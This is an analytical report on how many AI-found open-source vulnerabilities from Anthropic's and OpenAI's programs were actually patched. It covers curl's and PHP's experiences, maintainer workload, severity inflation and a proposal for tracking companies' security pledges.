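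Secrecy probably accounts for much of the gap. Anthropic's disclosure policy is generally to wait after a patch comes out before publishing the technical details, so that users have time to install the patch. The wait was 45 days for the reports in question and will be 30 days for new reports from January. During that time the ledger may still list a patched flaw as "disclosed", meaning reported to the maintainer. Anthropic also delays publishing CVE identifiers, and its November dashboard counted 230 CVEs but listed fewer than 100.

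But a 45-day wait can't explain the whole gap. The dashboard already listed 421 patched flaws when Garrity wrote about it on 8 September. On 2 November, 55 days later, the ledger listed only 217 flaws as fixed. At least 204 of the 421 were therefore still not marked as fixed after the normal wait had ended. Anthropic may have extended the wait for some of them, as its policy allows, or it may be slow to update the ledger. Either way, the ledger is a poor measure of how many flaws maintainers have patched.

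Between September and November, the ledger's count of fixes rose by 15, from 202 to 217, while the dashboard's rose by 208, from 421 to 629. VulnCheck's claim that Anthropic recorded just 15 more fixes while adding nearly 12,000 findings therefore matches only the ledger. By the dashboard's count, patching continued, though it was slow compared with discovery.

VulnCheck is right that Anthropic should explain why its own records differ. In September the number of CVEs also differed, with 70 on one of Anthropic's lists and 82 on another. Outsiders also can't check the larger number as they can the smaller one, because anyone can look up the project and find the fix for a flaw that Anthropic has revealed, but they have only the company's total for the other 412.

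Press coverage made the figures harder to follow. Poireault reported that the ledger had 4,866 findings reported but not yet fixed, 217 fixed, 193 that Anthropic had yet to report, 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn, for a total of 7,349. Poireault described all but the duplicates and withdrawn findings as validated, although most of Anthropic's reports had not gone through outside review. The article also put the fixed share at less than 0.5% of all findings, but 217 out of 37,966 is 0.57%.

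VulnCheck suspected an error in the ledger because filtering for "disclosed" findings gives a higher number than its own count. The filter probably includes flaws that maintainers have fixed since Anthropic disclosed them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) puts the number of disclosed entries at 5,087, which is close to the 5,083 obtained by adding the 217 fixed findings to Poireault's 4,866.

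### Duplicates and flaws patched before the report

Garrity warned in September that the longer Anthropic held on to its findings, the more likely someone else was to find and fix the flaws first. By November, the number of duplicates in the ledger had risen from 2 to more than 1,600, which VulnCheck presented as confirmation of the warning.

Anthropic's ledger defines a duplicate as a finding that turned out to be the same flaw as another of Anthropic's own findings. If the flaw was already known from elsewhere, the entry is listed as "withdrawn" or carries a separate verdict on its page. EconoTimes also notes that the earlier ledger called its two corresponding entries "merged", so the categories aren't directly comparable. The jump in duplicates mostly shows that Anthropic had been counting, and often reporting, the same flaw more than once. This quality-control failure affected more than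 a fifth of the ledger's entries, but it isn't evidence that other people found the flaws first.

Garrity's warning has better evidence. Of the findings Anthropic had revealed by September, 18 already had a patch when Anthropic reported them. AISLE's OpenSSL flaw is a similar case. If all 18 are among the 202 findings the ledger marked as fixed at the time, about 9% of those fixes can't have resulted from Anthropic's reports.

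Anthropic's glossary defines "patched upstream" as a patch that arrived after the report, so the dashboard's count of 629 should exclude flaws that were fixed before Anthropic reported them. But a maintainer who patched a flaw after the report could already have been working on it or have heard about it from someone else. Anthropic wrote in November that it was seeing more such rediscoveries. The number of flaws fixed because of Anthropic's reports is therefore probably somewhat lower than 629.

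### What the 94.2% true positive rate covers

Anthropic's true positive rate of 94.2% is the 6,009 confirmed findings divided by the 6,376 that outside firms reviewed. The firms reviewed only 17% of the 37,966 candidates, and these are not a random sample, because Anthropic prioritizes flaws that look serious. One therefore can't apply the rate to all the candidates and conclude that the models have found nearly 36,000 real flaws.

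VulnCheck questioned how the true-positive rate could rise from 90.8% in May to 94.2% in November while duplicates and withdrawals increased. This was possible partly because duplicates count as true positives, so finding more of them doesn't lower the rate. VulnCheck also pointed to the many reports rejected by the maintainer of curl, a widely used data transfer tool. Those reports aren't included in the rate because they came through Anthropic's opt-in scanner, which sends findings before a person has reviewed them.

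However, part of the rise needs explaining, because the number of reviewed findings left unconfirmed fell from 432 on 26 August to 367 on 2 November. The August figure comes from EconoTimes, which reports that the firms had reviewed 5,008 findings and confirmed 4,576. Reviewing more findings can't reduce the number left unconfirmed, so Anthropic or the firms must have changed or removed at least 65 earlier results. There could be a good reason, such as a firm correcting a verdict or Anthropic deleting duplicates. Anthropic's notes explain why other totals fell, but not this one.

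Removing unconfirmed findings from the count has a modest effect on the rate, which would have been 93.3% if all 432 had stayed in alongside the 6,009 confirmed ones.

### Which denominator to use

The same program can look like an almost total failure or a slow start, depending on the two numbers one divides.

| Fixes counted | Divided by | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 217 marked "fixed" in the ledger | 37,966 candidates | 0.6% |
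| 629 patched upstream | 37,966 candidates | 1.7% |
| 629 patched upstream | 5,087 reported findings | 12.4% |
| 629 patched upstream, if all were reported by 22 May | 1,596 findings reported by 22 May | 39% at most |

Dividing fixes by candidates measures what share of the models' output has led to a fix. That helps in deciding whether Anthropic should do more scanning, but it is unfair to maintainers, who can't fix flaws that nobody has told them about. It also penalizes Anthropic for scanning more. If its models had produced another 10,000 candidates on 1 November, the rate would have dropped even though no software had become less safe.

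The 12.4% is the better measure because it includes only flaws that Anthropic had reported. But it mixes reports that maintainers received in the spring with others that arrived days before the count. The ledger listed about 2,300 reported findings in late August, including the fixed ones, and about 5,100 on 2 November. Unless Anthropic was late in listing them, more than half of the reports were still within the normal 90-day deadline.

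Recent growth in the number of candidates also distorts the shares calculated from it. On 8 October, Anthropic put the total at more than 29,000. If that figure was up to date, nearly a quarter of the candidates in the November count were less than a month old.

The fairest measure is the share of reports from one period that maintainers have fixed after a set time. Anthropic doesn't publish the figures needed to calculate this, but its totals put limits on it. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 findings and knew of 97 patches, or 6% of that group. By 2 November, when each of those reports was at least 164 days old, it knew of 629 patches in total. If all 629 were for the May group, maintainers would have fixed 39% of it. The real share is almost certainly lower, because some of those patches must have been for newer reports.

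This upper limit is approximate because Anthropic has since withdrawn some findings and marked others as duplicates, and some of these were probably in the May group. If 200 of the 1,596 should not count, for example, the limit rises to 45%. Even then, more than half of the flaws Anthropic reported in its first months very likely had no recorded fix long after the usual 90 days had passed.

Cornelißen runs KIberschutz, an AI-assisted search much smaller than Anthropic's. It has reported 120 flaws to 15 projects, an average of eight each, which is close to Anthropic's seven and a half. By its own count, 80% of the flaws are now fixed, which Cornelißen attributes to the checking that KIberschutz does before each report. The projects may also have been easier to work with, and Cornelißen has an interest in presenting the method favorably, but the result suggests that low fix rates aren't inevitable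 when AI finds the flaws.

### How many patches Anthropic may have missed

In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Most reports were still early in the 90-day period. Some maintainers fix flaws without publishing an advisory, so Anthropic has to use Claude to search for those patches and probably misses some. Maintainers also already had more work than they could handle, and Anthropic's reports were adding to it.

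In early June, Schneier objected that almost none of the flaws had a patch. Many of the reports were only weeks old, so it was reasonable then to argue that there had been too little time to fix the flaws. By late August, that argument no longer applied to anything Anthropic had reported in May.

Patches that Anthropic missed would change the overall result only if there were many of them. For half of the 5,087 reported findings to have been fixed, it must have missed about 1,900 patches, or three for every one it found. In May, 88 of the 97 patches it knew about had a public identifier, so its search for unannounced fixes had added few. Unannounced fixes may be rare, or the search may be bad at finding them.

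Maintainers have fixed few of the flaws, probably mainly because they lack time, and they seem to have dealt with the most serious ones first. By 22 May they had patched 75 of the 530 flaws rated high or critical (14%), compared with 22 of the other 1,066 (2%). They had therefore removed somewhat more risk than the number of patches alone suggests.

Anthropic also wrote in May that a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average. That average can only include flaws that maintainers had already patched, because the others had no patch date yet. It therefore doesn't measure how long a typical report waits for a fix.

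In June, Garrity counted ten findings that Anthropic had not disclosed by the 90-day deadline, and expected 168 more to reach that deadline within a month. On 16 November, Anthropic acknowledged that it still had not published some high- and critical-severity flaws it had reported more than 90 days earlier. It gave the maintainers another 30 days and plans to start publishing the reports on 1 January 2027. Outsiders should then be able to check whether the affected projects still have the flaws.

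## Have programs that supply patches done better?

Programs that supply patches have probably done better, but the published figures don't show how much the patches themselves contributed. Engineers in OpenAI's Patch the Planet write fixes as well as report flaws. By early November 2026, participating projects had accepted fixes for 23% of the issues reported to them, compared with 12.4% for Anthropic's open-source reports. Patch the Planet's best-known case involved two critical flaws in the PHP programming language, which PHP's own developers fixed. Companies that repair their own software report much larger numbers, but outsiders can't check most of them.

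### How Patch the Planet works

OpenAI funds security engineers, mostly from Trail of Bits, to work on open-source projects whose maintainers want help. An engineer first asks the maintainer what the project needs and which parts of the code have had little attention. The engineer then spends a week on the project, using OpenAI's models to search for flaws. Two more companies, HackerOne and Calif, help with triage, disclosure and further searches.

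One search method uses a program that reads past CVEs, identifies the kind of error that caused each one and looks for the same error elsewhere. AI judges discard duplicates and weak candidates, and an engineer confirms the rest. Another method gives the same input to several programs that follow the same standard. If one cryptography library accepts a certificate and another rejects it, at least one may have a bug.

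According to OpenAI, engineers reproduce each security problem before reporting it, compare it with the project's documentation, remove duplicates and reassess the severity. Trail of Bits found that models tend to rate everything as critical unless someone gives them the project's own criteria, so the last step matters. The engineers can then write and test a fix, but the maintainer decides whether to accept it and how to disclose the flaw.

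In the first week, maintainers merged 37 patches into the projects' code and closed 19 of the 51 issues with a fix. If all 37 patches came from that week's 64 pull requests, maintainers had already merged 58% of those requests.

But not all of those 37 patches repaired security flaws. The week's pull requests also included new features for a cryptography library and a clearer confirmation message for administrators of PyPI, the main registry of Python packages. Trail of Bits thought its best contributions were arguably not bug fixes.

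By 5 November the program covered 72 codebases, and Trail of Bits gave these totals:

| Stage | Issues | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 2,055 | 100% |
| Awaiting a patch | 1,376 | 67% |
| Patch written but not merged | 207 | 10% |
| Patch merged upstream | 472 | 23% |

Two-thirds of the issues had no patch, which is a lot for a program that promises "patches, not just findings". Engineers had written 679 patches, about nine per codebase. If each codebase got one week of one engineer's time, the remaining 1,376 issues would take one engineer about 146 more weeks at the same rate, and the 4,458 Anthropic reports without a known patch would take about nine years. These estimates are rough because the engineers spent part of each week looking for flaws and some projects may have received more than a week. But they suggest that a company spending hundreds of millions of dollars on credits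 could afford many of the missing patches.

### The PHP response

PHP runs about 70% of the websites whose server-side language is known. On 21 October 2026 its developers released fixes for two flaws, together nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in. EconoTimes' *PHP Moves Security Fixes Forward After Vulnerability IDs Leak* (2026) lists the severity of each flaw as 9.2 out of 10.

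The first flaw was that if a request reached PHP's memory limit while PHP was preparing data, PHP could leave the data half-prepared and later treat it as valid. The second was that after a fatal error, PHP could keep using memory that belonged to an earlier request. Nearly every request passes through these parts of PHP, so a careless repair could have broken many websites.

A PHP developer had seen the first signs of the memory-limit problem in 2024, while fixing a different flaw that an outside audit had found. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains why the problem then went unfixed for so long. The security team drafted several repairs, but each risked breaking existing software, creating a new way to crash servers, or forcing many add-on developers to change their code. Nobody had a working attack, the team made decisions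 by consensus, and its few experts had other duties. The foundation, a nonprofit that pays some of PHP's developers, called the delay "a structural failure".

Patch the Planet helped end the delay by showing how dangerous the problem was. Calif began auditing PHP for the program on 30 July, and on 11 August one of its researchers reported a way to run code on PHP servers. OpenAI credits the discovery to Calif's use of its GPT-5.6 Sol model. OpenAI's own researchers reported the same underlying cause that day and found more attack methods in September. Wiz, a cloud security company outside the program, reported an attack on 24 August.

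The foundation's security staff made the repair their top priority from 11 August. Several people worked on it full time, eventually through weekends and around the clock. PHP released the fixes 71 days after Calif's report. OpenAI says it "led a coalition" of maintainers, researchers and security companies, but also that PHP's maintainers led the fixes and the release. The PHP Foundation says the work would have been impossible without its funding.

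This case is therefore better evidence for paying maintainers than for giving them patches. OpenAI's program contributed technical help and a working attack, which settled a months-long argument. Wiz's report came only 13 days after Calif's, so PHP would probably have learned of the danger that month anyway. Earlier in the year, the foundation also worked with Alpha-Omega to scan PHP with Claude Mythos, but in its account it doesn't credit that scan with finding either flaw.

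The companies involved kept the flaws secret while Cloudflare and others prepared protections for websites. This worked until 20 October, two days before the patches were due, when the flaws' CVE numbers began circulating online. PHP released the patches the next day. Some attackers may have known about the flaws even earlier, because Amazon recorded an attempted attack four days before the patches came out, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). Several other security companies also saw attempts before the release, according to Arghire's *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors* (2026).

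In *How the security community found the PHP flaws but stumbled*, Krazit (2026) called the process a model in some ways but wrote that it broke down "at the moment of truth". Many sites went offline as a precaution before the patches came out. Once PHP released them, server operators spent the day working out whether they used PHP, where to get the update and how to tell that it had installed.

OpenAI then proposed a five-stage plan for handling similar flaws, in which maintainers decide who learns about a flaw first (Zorz, 2026, *AI-found bugs are expected to rise, and OpenAI has a five-stage response*). Telling more companies protects more websites before the release but makes a leak more likely.

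The October repair was also incomplete. *PHP opravuje sedm kritických chyb, phpAfterShell obchází říjnovou záplatu* (PeRu) reports that PHP's next security release, on 19 November, fixed 17 flaws, including phpAfterShell, a way around the October patch. Seven of the 17 were critical, as *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) also reports. Another serious flaw had become public two days after the October release, and PHP planned to fix it in November, according to *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* (Arghire, 2026). Attackers had almost four weeks to study that flaw before a fix was due. Anyone who had recorded PHP2Shell as fixed in October would have needed to correct that a month later.

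OpenSSF's *The PHP Security Wake-Up Call* (2026) argues that writing fixes is only the first step because PHP's developers don't control the servers that run PHP. Companies that build PHP into their products have to include the new version, and whoever operates each server has to install it. OpenSSF wants governments to fund maintainers and to push vendors and operators to update. Patch the Planet's 472 merged fixes likewise help only the users who install them.

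### Owners that fix their own code

A company that finds a flaw in its own software can order its staff to fix it. OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing* describes one effort in which the company assigned more than 250 people to find, confirm and fix flaws in its systems, and treated the work as an emergency. Few open-source projects could find that many people.

Developers and their partners have published several large counts of such repairs. The table compares three of them with Patch the Planet's total.

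| Fixes | Who counted | What counts as a fix | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 472, Patch the Planet | Trail of Bits | A patch merged into an open-source project | Partly; merged changes are usually public, but some reports are private |
| 271, Firefox | Mozilla | A flaw that Mozilla repaired in its own browser | Partly; the code is public |
| 2,100, Claude Security, in three weeks | Anthropic | A flaw patched with the tool's help | No, where customers' code is private |
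| 500,000, Codex Security | OpenAI | A finding that the tool automatically judged to be fixed | No, where users' code is private |

Mozilla's count of 271 fixes is the most credible of the three owners' counts because Mozilla knows its own code and had to change it to fix each flaw. Outsiders can look for those changes, but matching them to a list of 271 would be difficult because Mozilla often groups several memory errors under one CVE and keeps many security reports private for a while after a fix.

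Firefox also provides rare evidence that a fix hindered attackers. During a safety test, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found a flaw in the browser, and Mozilla patched it two days before Pwn2Own Berlin, a contest in which researchers win prizes for breaking into widely used software. OpenAI reports that five of the six teams registered to attack Firefox withdrew because of the patch, and that nobody broke into the browser at the contest. This account covers a single flaw and comes from the company whose model found it, but withdrawals from a public contest are still better evidence of effect than a count of patches.

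Anthropic's figure of 2,100 fixes in three weeks is more than three times the 629 open-source patches it knew of by November. The customers using Claude Security had chosen to scan their code and could approve the repairs themselves. But the total combines the work of many organizations, and outsiders can't tell how serious the flaws were or how many of the patches had reached working systems.

OpenAI's figure of half a million is the hardest to interpret. It is more than five times the number of CVEs published worldwide in 2026 through 9 November, so most of the findings can't have been flaws with public identifiers. A programmer may have repaired a flaw that was "automatically determined" to be fixed, but it's also possible that someone deleted the code or that a second scan missed the problem. OpenAI could have people check a random sample of a few hundred findings and publish the error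 rate.

The three owners give their counts without saying how many confirmed flaws remain unfixed, so nobody can calculate a repair rate from them. Mozilla's 271 could be nearly all of the flaws it found or a small share of them.

### What explains the difference

The companies control their code and have paid staff, which probably explains most of the gap between their totals and the open-source ones. The staff may matter more than the control. Firefox is open source too, but Mozilla employs people to maintain it. PHP's developers controlled their code in 2024 but left a dangerous problem unfixed until they had a working attack and several people free to deal with it.

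The gap between Patch the Planet's 23% and Anthropic's 12.4% is smaller and has more possible causes. One is that Patch the Planet works with maintainers who agreed to take part, while Anthropic has sent reports to 680 projects, many of which didn't ask for them. Even if all 629 known patches were for the 3,635 reports that maintainers had acknowledged, only 17% of those reports would have been fixed. Leaving out maintainers who never answered could close almost half the gap, although acknowledging a report takes much less commitment than joining a program.

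Checking reports beforehand also helps, but false alarms alone can't account for the difference. If a fifth of the 3,225 reports that Anthropic sent without outside review were mistaken, removing them would raise its share only to 14%. Mistaken reports could still do more damage than this calculation shows, because a maintainer who has wasted time on several may be slower to read the next one.

Differences in counting and timing could bias the comparison in either direction. Anthropic's totals cover suspected security flaws, while Patch the Planet's "issues" may include ordinary bugs, which can be easier to fix. Many of Anthropic's reports were recent at the November count, and Trail of Bits doesn't give the ages of its issues. Patch the Planet's 23% falls within the 6% to 39% range for the reports Anthropic had sent by 22 May, so those older reports may have done just as well.

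Maintainers had merged 70% of the patches in Patch the Planet's totals, compared with a merge rate of 23% for all issues. Some of the gap is inevitable, because an issue without a patch can't reach the "merged" stage. The engineers may also have started with the easiest repairs.

A maintainer with a good report doesn't always need a patch. In the program's first week, Trail of Bits privately reported a group of flaws in aiohttp, a Python networking library, and its maintainers wrote and merged all eight fixes themselves within hours. Other maintainers valued the patches they received. One told Trail of Bits that the patches worked and "only needed minor tweaks", though the firm chose which comments to publish. A supplied patch probably helps most when the maintainers have little time and the repair is simple. PHP's team, by contrast, already had several possible repairs and had trouble choosing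 one.

### What a fair comparison would need

Both programs would have to count the same thing. They could include only security flaws that a person had confirmed, sort them by severity and measure time from the day the maintainer received the report. The main result would be the share of flaws with a fix in a released version after 90 days. Each program should count a fix whoever wrote it, so that maintainers like aiohttp's don't make supplied patches look better than they are. Both programs should also reopen a case if the fix proves incomplete, as PHP's did.

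Even matching definitions wouldn't separate the effect of patches from the effect of choosing willing projects. Trail of Bits could test this within Patch the Planet by taking confirmed flaws of moderate severity from its backlog of 1,376 issues and choosing half at random to receive a patch immediately. Maintainers would get equally detailed reports for the other half, with an offer of a patch after 90 days. Because the projects would be the same, a large difference in repair rates would be strong evidence that the patches were responsible.

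The experiment should leave out the most dangerous flaws, since delaying help with those could put users at risk. It would cause little disruption for the rest, because the engineers can't patch the whole backlog at once and have to choose an order anyway. Trail of Bits should also record the hours its engineers and the maintainers spend on each flaw. If patches raised the repair rate by ten percentage points but took most of an engineer's week, checking more reports might be a better use of the money.

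## Did the programs lighten maintainers' work or add to it?

For curl, the best-documented case, Anthropic's scanning mostly added work, although some of it was well worth doing. Its scanner found one of the worst flaws in curl's recent history. Anthropic later sent the maintainers 45 supposed vulnerabilities in one email, and they accepted five, all minor. Some projects have asked Anthropic for more unchecked reports, and others have asked it to slow down.

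### curl's first report from Mythos

curl, the data transfer tool, has an estimated 30 billion installations. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, signed a contract for access to Claude Mythos Preview, but weeks passed and the access did not come, according to a passage from Stenberg's blog reposted on bubbles.town. Someone else ended up running the model on curl's code and passing on the results.

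The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Cornelißen recounts that after hours of checking, only one remained, and it was of low severity. Stenberg (2026) stressed that the title *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* was in the singular. A secondary summary, also titled *Mythos Finds a curl Vulnerability*, describes three of the others as shortcomings that curl's documentation already covered and the fourth as an ordinary bug. Stenberg concluded that the excitement about the model had so far been "primarily marketing".

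Five findings are a small sample, and flaws in curl are hard to find because people have audited and tested its code for years. But the model had labeled all five "confirmed" before curl's security team looked at them.

By summer the maintainers were so tired of vulnerability reports that they accepted none in July. Stenberg (2026), in *All posts by Daniel Stenberg*, wrote that the team felt relief within days and went back to reviewing new features and improving documentation. No emergency came up, though Stenberg could not yet rule out that attackers had benefited from the break.

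Anthropic caused only part of this load. In the autumn Stenberg wrote that curl had received hundreds of reports within a few months, all made with some help from AI. Most were accurate, and the reports of invented flaws seen in earlier years had practically disappeared since spring. This accuracy made the job harder in one way, because maintainers can't ignore a report that is probably right.

### A report worth having

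On 15 September Luna Tong of Anthropic reported a much more serious flaw, found with the company's new scanner. If someone used curl to upload data to a malicious server, the server could make curl use memory it had already freed, and might then run its own code on that person's machine.

The report gave the curl team extra work, but of the kind a security team exists to do. The team confirmed the flaw within hours and brought its next release forward by two weeks, to 14 October. It rated the flaw high, a level it had last used in 2023. Stenberg considered a successful attack very unlikely, since it required many conditions to be met and a crash was more likely, but he called both the report and its working demonstration "awesome".

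### What a project signs up for

Anthropic opened the scanner to other projects on 8 October under the name OSS Scanner. It is modeled on OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that tests open-source programs by feeding them huge numbers of unusual inputs.

According to *OSS Scanner* (Cornelißen, 2026), a core maintainer applies through GitHub and supplies a contact address and a file of build instructions. Anthropic verifies the applicant by hand and decides case by case whether the project is important enough. Accepted projects get regular free scans and can pause or leave at any time. Nine projects were listed two days after the launch.

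Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) describes an optional fast track that skips the wait for human review. Only AI agents cross-check the findings before Anthropic sends them. Each report includes a way to reproduce the problem, an explanation and, where possible, a suggested patch.

Under the service's agreement, maintainers must verify every report and patch before changing their code. Anthropic warns that a suggested patch may be incomplete or break something, and it limits its total liability to $1,000.

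Anthropic sets no publication deadline for these reports unless it later confirms a finding by hand. A deadline on unchecked findings would be unfair, as Cornelißen accepts, but without one, a report of a real flaw can go unanswered indefinitely without anyone following up.

### The 45 reports

On 26 October curl began requiring researchers to post suspected flaws of low or medium severity on its public issue tracker. Only reports of high and critical flaws stay private. Stenberg blamed an "avalanche" of reports that had strained all the key maintainers. Handling such flaws in public lets outsiders help assess and fix them, but it also gives attackers a little more time to exploit them, which Stenberg regretted but saw no way to avoid.

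At about the same time, a curl maintainer enrolled the project in OSS Scanner. The match was odd, since Anthropic says it built the service for projects that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. Stenberg reasoned that if curl had not asked for the findings, someone else would probably have found the same problems and reported them separately.

Anthropic's email arrived on 5 November. It listed 45 claimed vulnerabilities, one rated medium and 44 low, and 23 ordinary bugs. Stenberg posted the 45 as public issues, spread over several days to soften the effect on the team. Under the service's agreement, maintainers must keep reports secret until they have fixed the flaw, so it is unclear whether Anthropic had agreed to the public posting.

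VulnCheck published a count on 9 November, when 34 of the reports were public. Nine days later, *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) gave the team's initial verdicts on all 45 reports.

| Verdict | 9 November | 18 November |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 6 | 5 |
| Not a vulnerability | 19 | 40 |
| Undecided | 9 | 0 |
| Total | 34 | 45 |

The number of accepted flaws fell by one. The team may have changed its mind about a report, or VulnCheck may have included someone else's, since a few other reports came in during the same days.

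VulnCheck used its count to question Anthropic's true positive rate, but the curl team considered 36 of the 40 reports it rejected as vulnerabilities to be real bugs with no security importance. Three others were not bugs, and one was completely wrong because the fix it proposed would have replaced correct code and introduced the flaw it described.

Of the 45 reports, 41 (91%) identified a real problem, but only 11% identified a vulnerability. Stenberg thought the reports were high quality but classified far too many problems as vulnerabilities. In this batch, 80% turned out to be ordinary bugs, compared with about 43% of the vulnerability reports curl received earlier in the year. Part of the difference arose because the curl team had recently raised its standard for what counts as a low-severity flaw.

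The curl maintainers dealt with 30 of the 41 problems in 13 days, leaving 11 open on 18 November. Some of the suggested patches were almost exactly right, but more often a person had to read an overlong report and write the fix. Many of the problems were theoretical, and no user had ever run into them. Stenberg wrote that the project might reconsider taking part if the findings stayed this trivial.

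wolfSSL, the cryptography project, was more enthusiastic about similar results. Cornelißen quotes its co-founder Todd Ouska, who said that all but two of 74 reports were valid and that five became CVEs. That is 97% valid, but only 7% became CVEs, a smaller share than the 11% curl accepted as vulnerabilities. A project that wants to hear about every bug will be happy with such a batch, while one that is struggling to keep up with security reports may not be.

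Anthropic's own test of the scanner could not have predicted curl's trouble, because it covered only findings rated high or critical and curl's batch contained nothing above medium. The company's usual outside reviewers checked 97 findings from 48 projects. They found that 85 met the standard for a normal report, 11 were real but duplicates, and one was wrong.

### Why inflated ratings matter

When Anthropic launched the service, it acknowledged that some maintainers had complained of exaggerated severity ratings. The largest reported gap between Claude's ratings and maintainers' is in an analysis cited by VulnCheck, in which Claude rated 91.5% of a set of findings critical or high and maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Cornelißen reports these figures secondhand and does not describe how the analysts chose the findings.

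In May, Anthropic reported that reviewers had assessed 1,752 findings that Mythos Preview rated high or critical in severity. They confirmed 1,094 (62.4%) at that level. Another 493 were real but less serious than the model had estimated, and the remaining 165 were not valid.

A maintainer who can't read every report at once uses the ratings to decide which to read first. If 100 reports arrive with the first pair of percentages, Claude marks about 92 as urgent, while the maintainer would mark about 51. Even if all 51 are among Claude's 92, the maintainer would consider only 56% of the reports Claude marked urgent to be urgent. Picking reports at random would give 51%, so the ratings hardly help.

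At curl, a high severity rating keeps a report private and may bring a release forward. Under Anthropic's new disclosure deadlines, an inflated rating could also leave maintainers about two weeks less before disclosure.

### The cost of checking, an illustrative calculation

Stenberg does not say how long the team spent on the 45 reports. If each report takes *h* hours to check and a share *p* of the reports describe real vulnerabilities, the checking time per real vulnerability is *h*/*p*. The table uses an invented figure of two hours per report.

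| Reports that are not real vulnerabilities | Hours of checking per real vulnerability |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2 |
| 50% | 4 |
| 80% | 10 |
| 89% (curl's 45 reports) | 18 |

The time per vulnerability rises slowly at first and then steeply. Going from 10% to 50% adds less than two hours, while going from 80% to 89% adds eight.

For curl, the answer depends on whether the maintainers wanted to learn of any bug or only of vulnerabilities. They spent 90 hours and got 41 useful reports, which works out to 2.2 hours per useful report but 18 hours per vulnerability. Neither figure includes the time needed to write, test and release the fixes.

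By October, Anthropic had sent maintainers nearly 5,000 unreviewed reports. At two hours each, checking them would take one person almost 10,000 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. Under Anthropic's normal process, the security firms it pays would have checked the reports first. Maintainers would still have had to read the reports the firms confirmed, so skipping that review added less than the full 10,000 hours to their work.

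### Who asked for more reports and who asked for fewer

In response to the complaint about unchecked reports, Anthropic says that projects asked for them. It had sent 1,129 unchecked reports at maintainers' request by 22 May, of which only 175 were high or critical by the model's estimate. Anthropic's May update also mentioned the maintainers who had asked it to slow down.

Both groups could be acting sensibly. A flaw is in the code whether or not anyone reports it, and a project with its own security staff can quickly check a finding that comes with a working demonstration. For a volunteer with a full inbox, the same report may only delay a more important repair. Anthropic does not say how many maintainers are in either group. Its reply also covers only some of the direct reports, because by November Anthropic was also skipping the review for other reasons.

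Anthropic makes some allowance for maintainers' workload. It says in its glossary that its teams decide when to contact maintainers based on how serious the findings are and how many reports the project already has. In May it also announced a partnership with Alpha-Omega, one of its donation recipients, to help maintainers process reports.

OSS Scanner itself does little for the projects with the fewest maintainers. Cornelißen objects that it helps the projects that need it least, such as PostgreSQL, OpenSSL and curl. Two people who maintain a library in the evenings can't check a stream of unverified reports, so they have to wait for a reviewer at Anthropic or one of its partner firms to get to the library's flaws.

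Other programs check more of the findings before sending them to maintainers, as Patch the Planet's engineers do. In a pilot, GitHub and its owner Microsoft turned thousands of raw AI findings into 99 checked reports for six projects, according to *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026). Maintainers received an average of about 17 reports per project and never had to see the rest of the findings.

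curl has had its best experience with AISLE, the company that also found the OpenSSL flaw before Anthropic reported it. AISLE's engineers pointed their AI tools at curl for about a year and found 35 published vulnerabilities, more than any other person or group ever has. They also contributed dozens of changes to the code themselves. Stenberg has "nothing but positive experiences" of working with them and credits the skilled people behind the tools. AISLE gave one project that attention for a year, though, and Anthropic has sent reports to 680.

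## How can adherence be tracked, and what would a scorecard show?

Outsiders can track adherence by recording the exact words of each pledge, deciding in advance what evidence would show it was kept, and checking again on set dates. Of fourteen pledges that Anthropic and OpenAI made in 2025 and 2026, four count as delivered under the rules proposed below. A stricter reading counts one and a more generous reading counts six, so the result depends heavily on the rules. Two earlier attempts to track technology companies' voluntary promises had similar problems.

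### The White House commitments

In July 2023 seven AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities, to protect their model weights (the files that make up a trained model) and to reward outsiders who report weaknesses. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies on how well they had kept these commitments.

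The researchers turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on a phrase in the original text. One indicator was whether a company had a program for detecting insider threats. With 16 companies, this made 480 scores. Two researchers scored every one independently and had to give a source and a quotation each time. They agreed on 363 scores (75.6%), and the whole team settled the other 117 by discussion. The team counted only what the companies had published by the end of 2024, and ignored leaks and press reports.

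OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, followed by Anthropic at 80%. The average was 53.3%, and Apple scored lowest, at 13.3%. The commitment closest to a defensive pledge was to help address society's greatest challenges. The White House gave research on combating cyber threats as one example of this. OpenAI met two of the three indicators for that commitment, and Anthropic met none.

The study's main weakness is that it measures what companies disclosed. A zero could mean that a company did nothing, or that it did the work but published nothing the researchers could find. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that only one of the eight commitments required companies to report publicly. They defend the method by arguing that companies control their own scores because they can publish more.

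Some companies also got credit too easily. Companies averaged 92.2% for marking AI-generated audio and images, partly because those that made no audio or image models passed automatically. The eight that did make such models averaged 83.9%. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some child exploitation there.

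A few mistakes can also change the result. The paper gives two averages for the security of model weights, 17% in its summary and 22.9% in its main text. The whole difference comes from Palantir, a data analysis company, which is listed among the companies that scored zero but has full marks in the table of individual scores. Three of the 480 scores moved the average by six percentage points. Readers can find the inconsistency only because the researchers published every score, which is a good reason for any tracker to do the same.

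### The Secure by Design pledge

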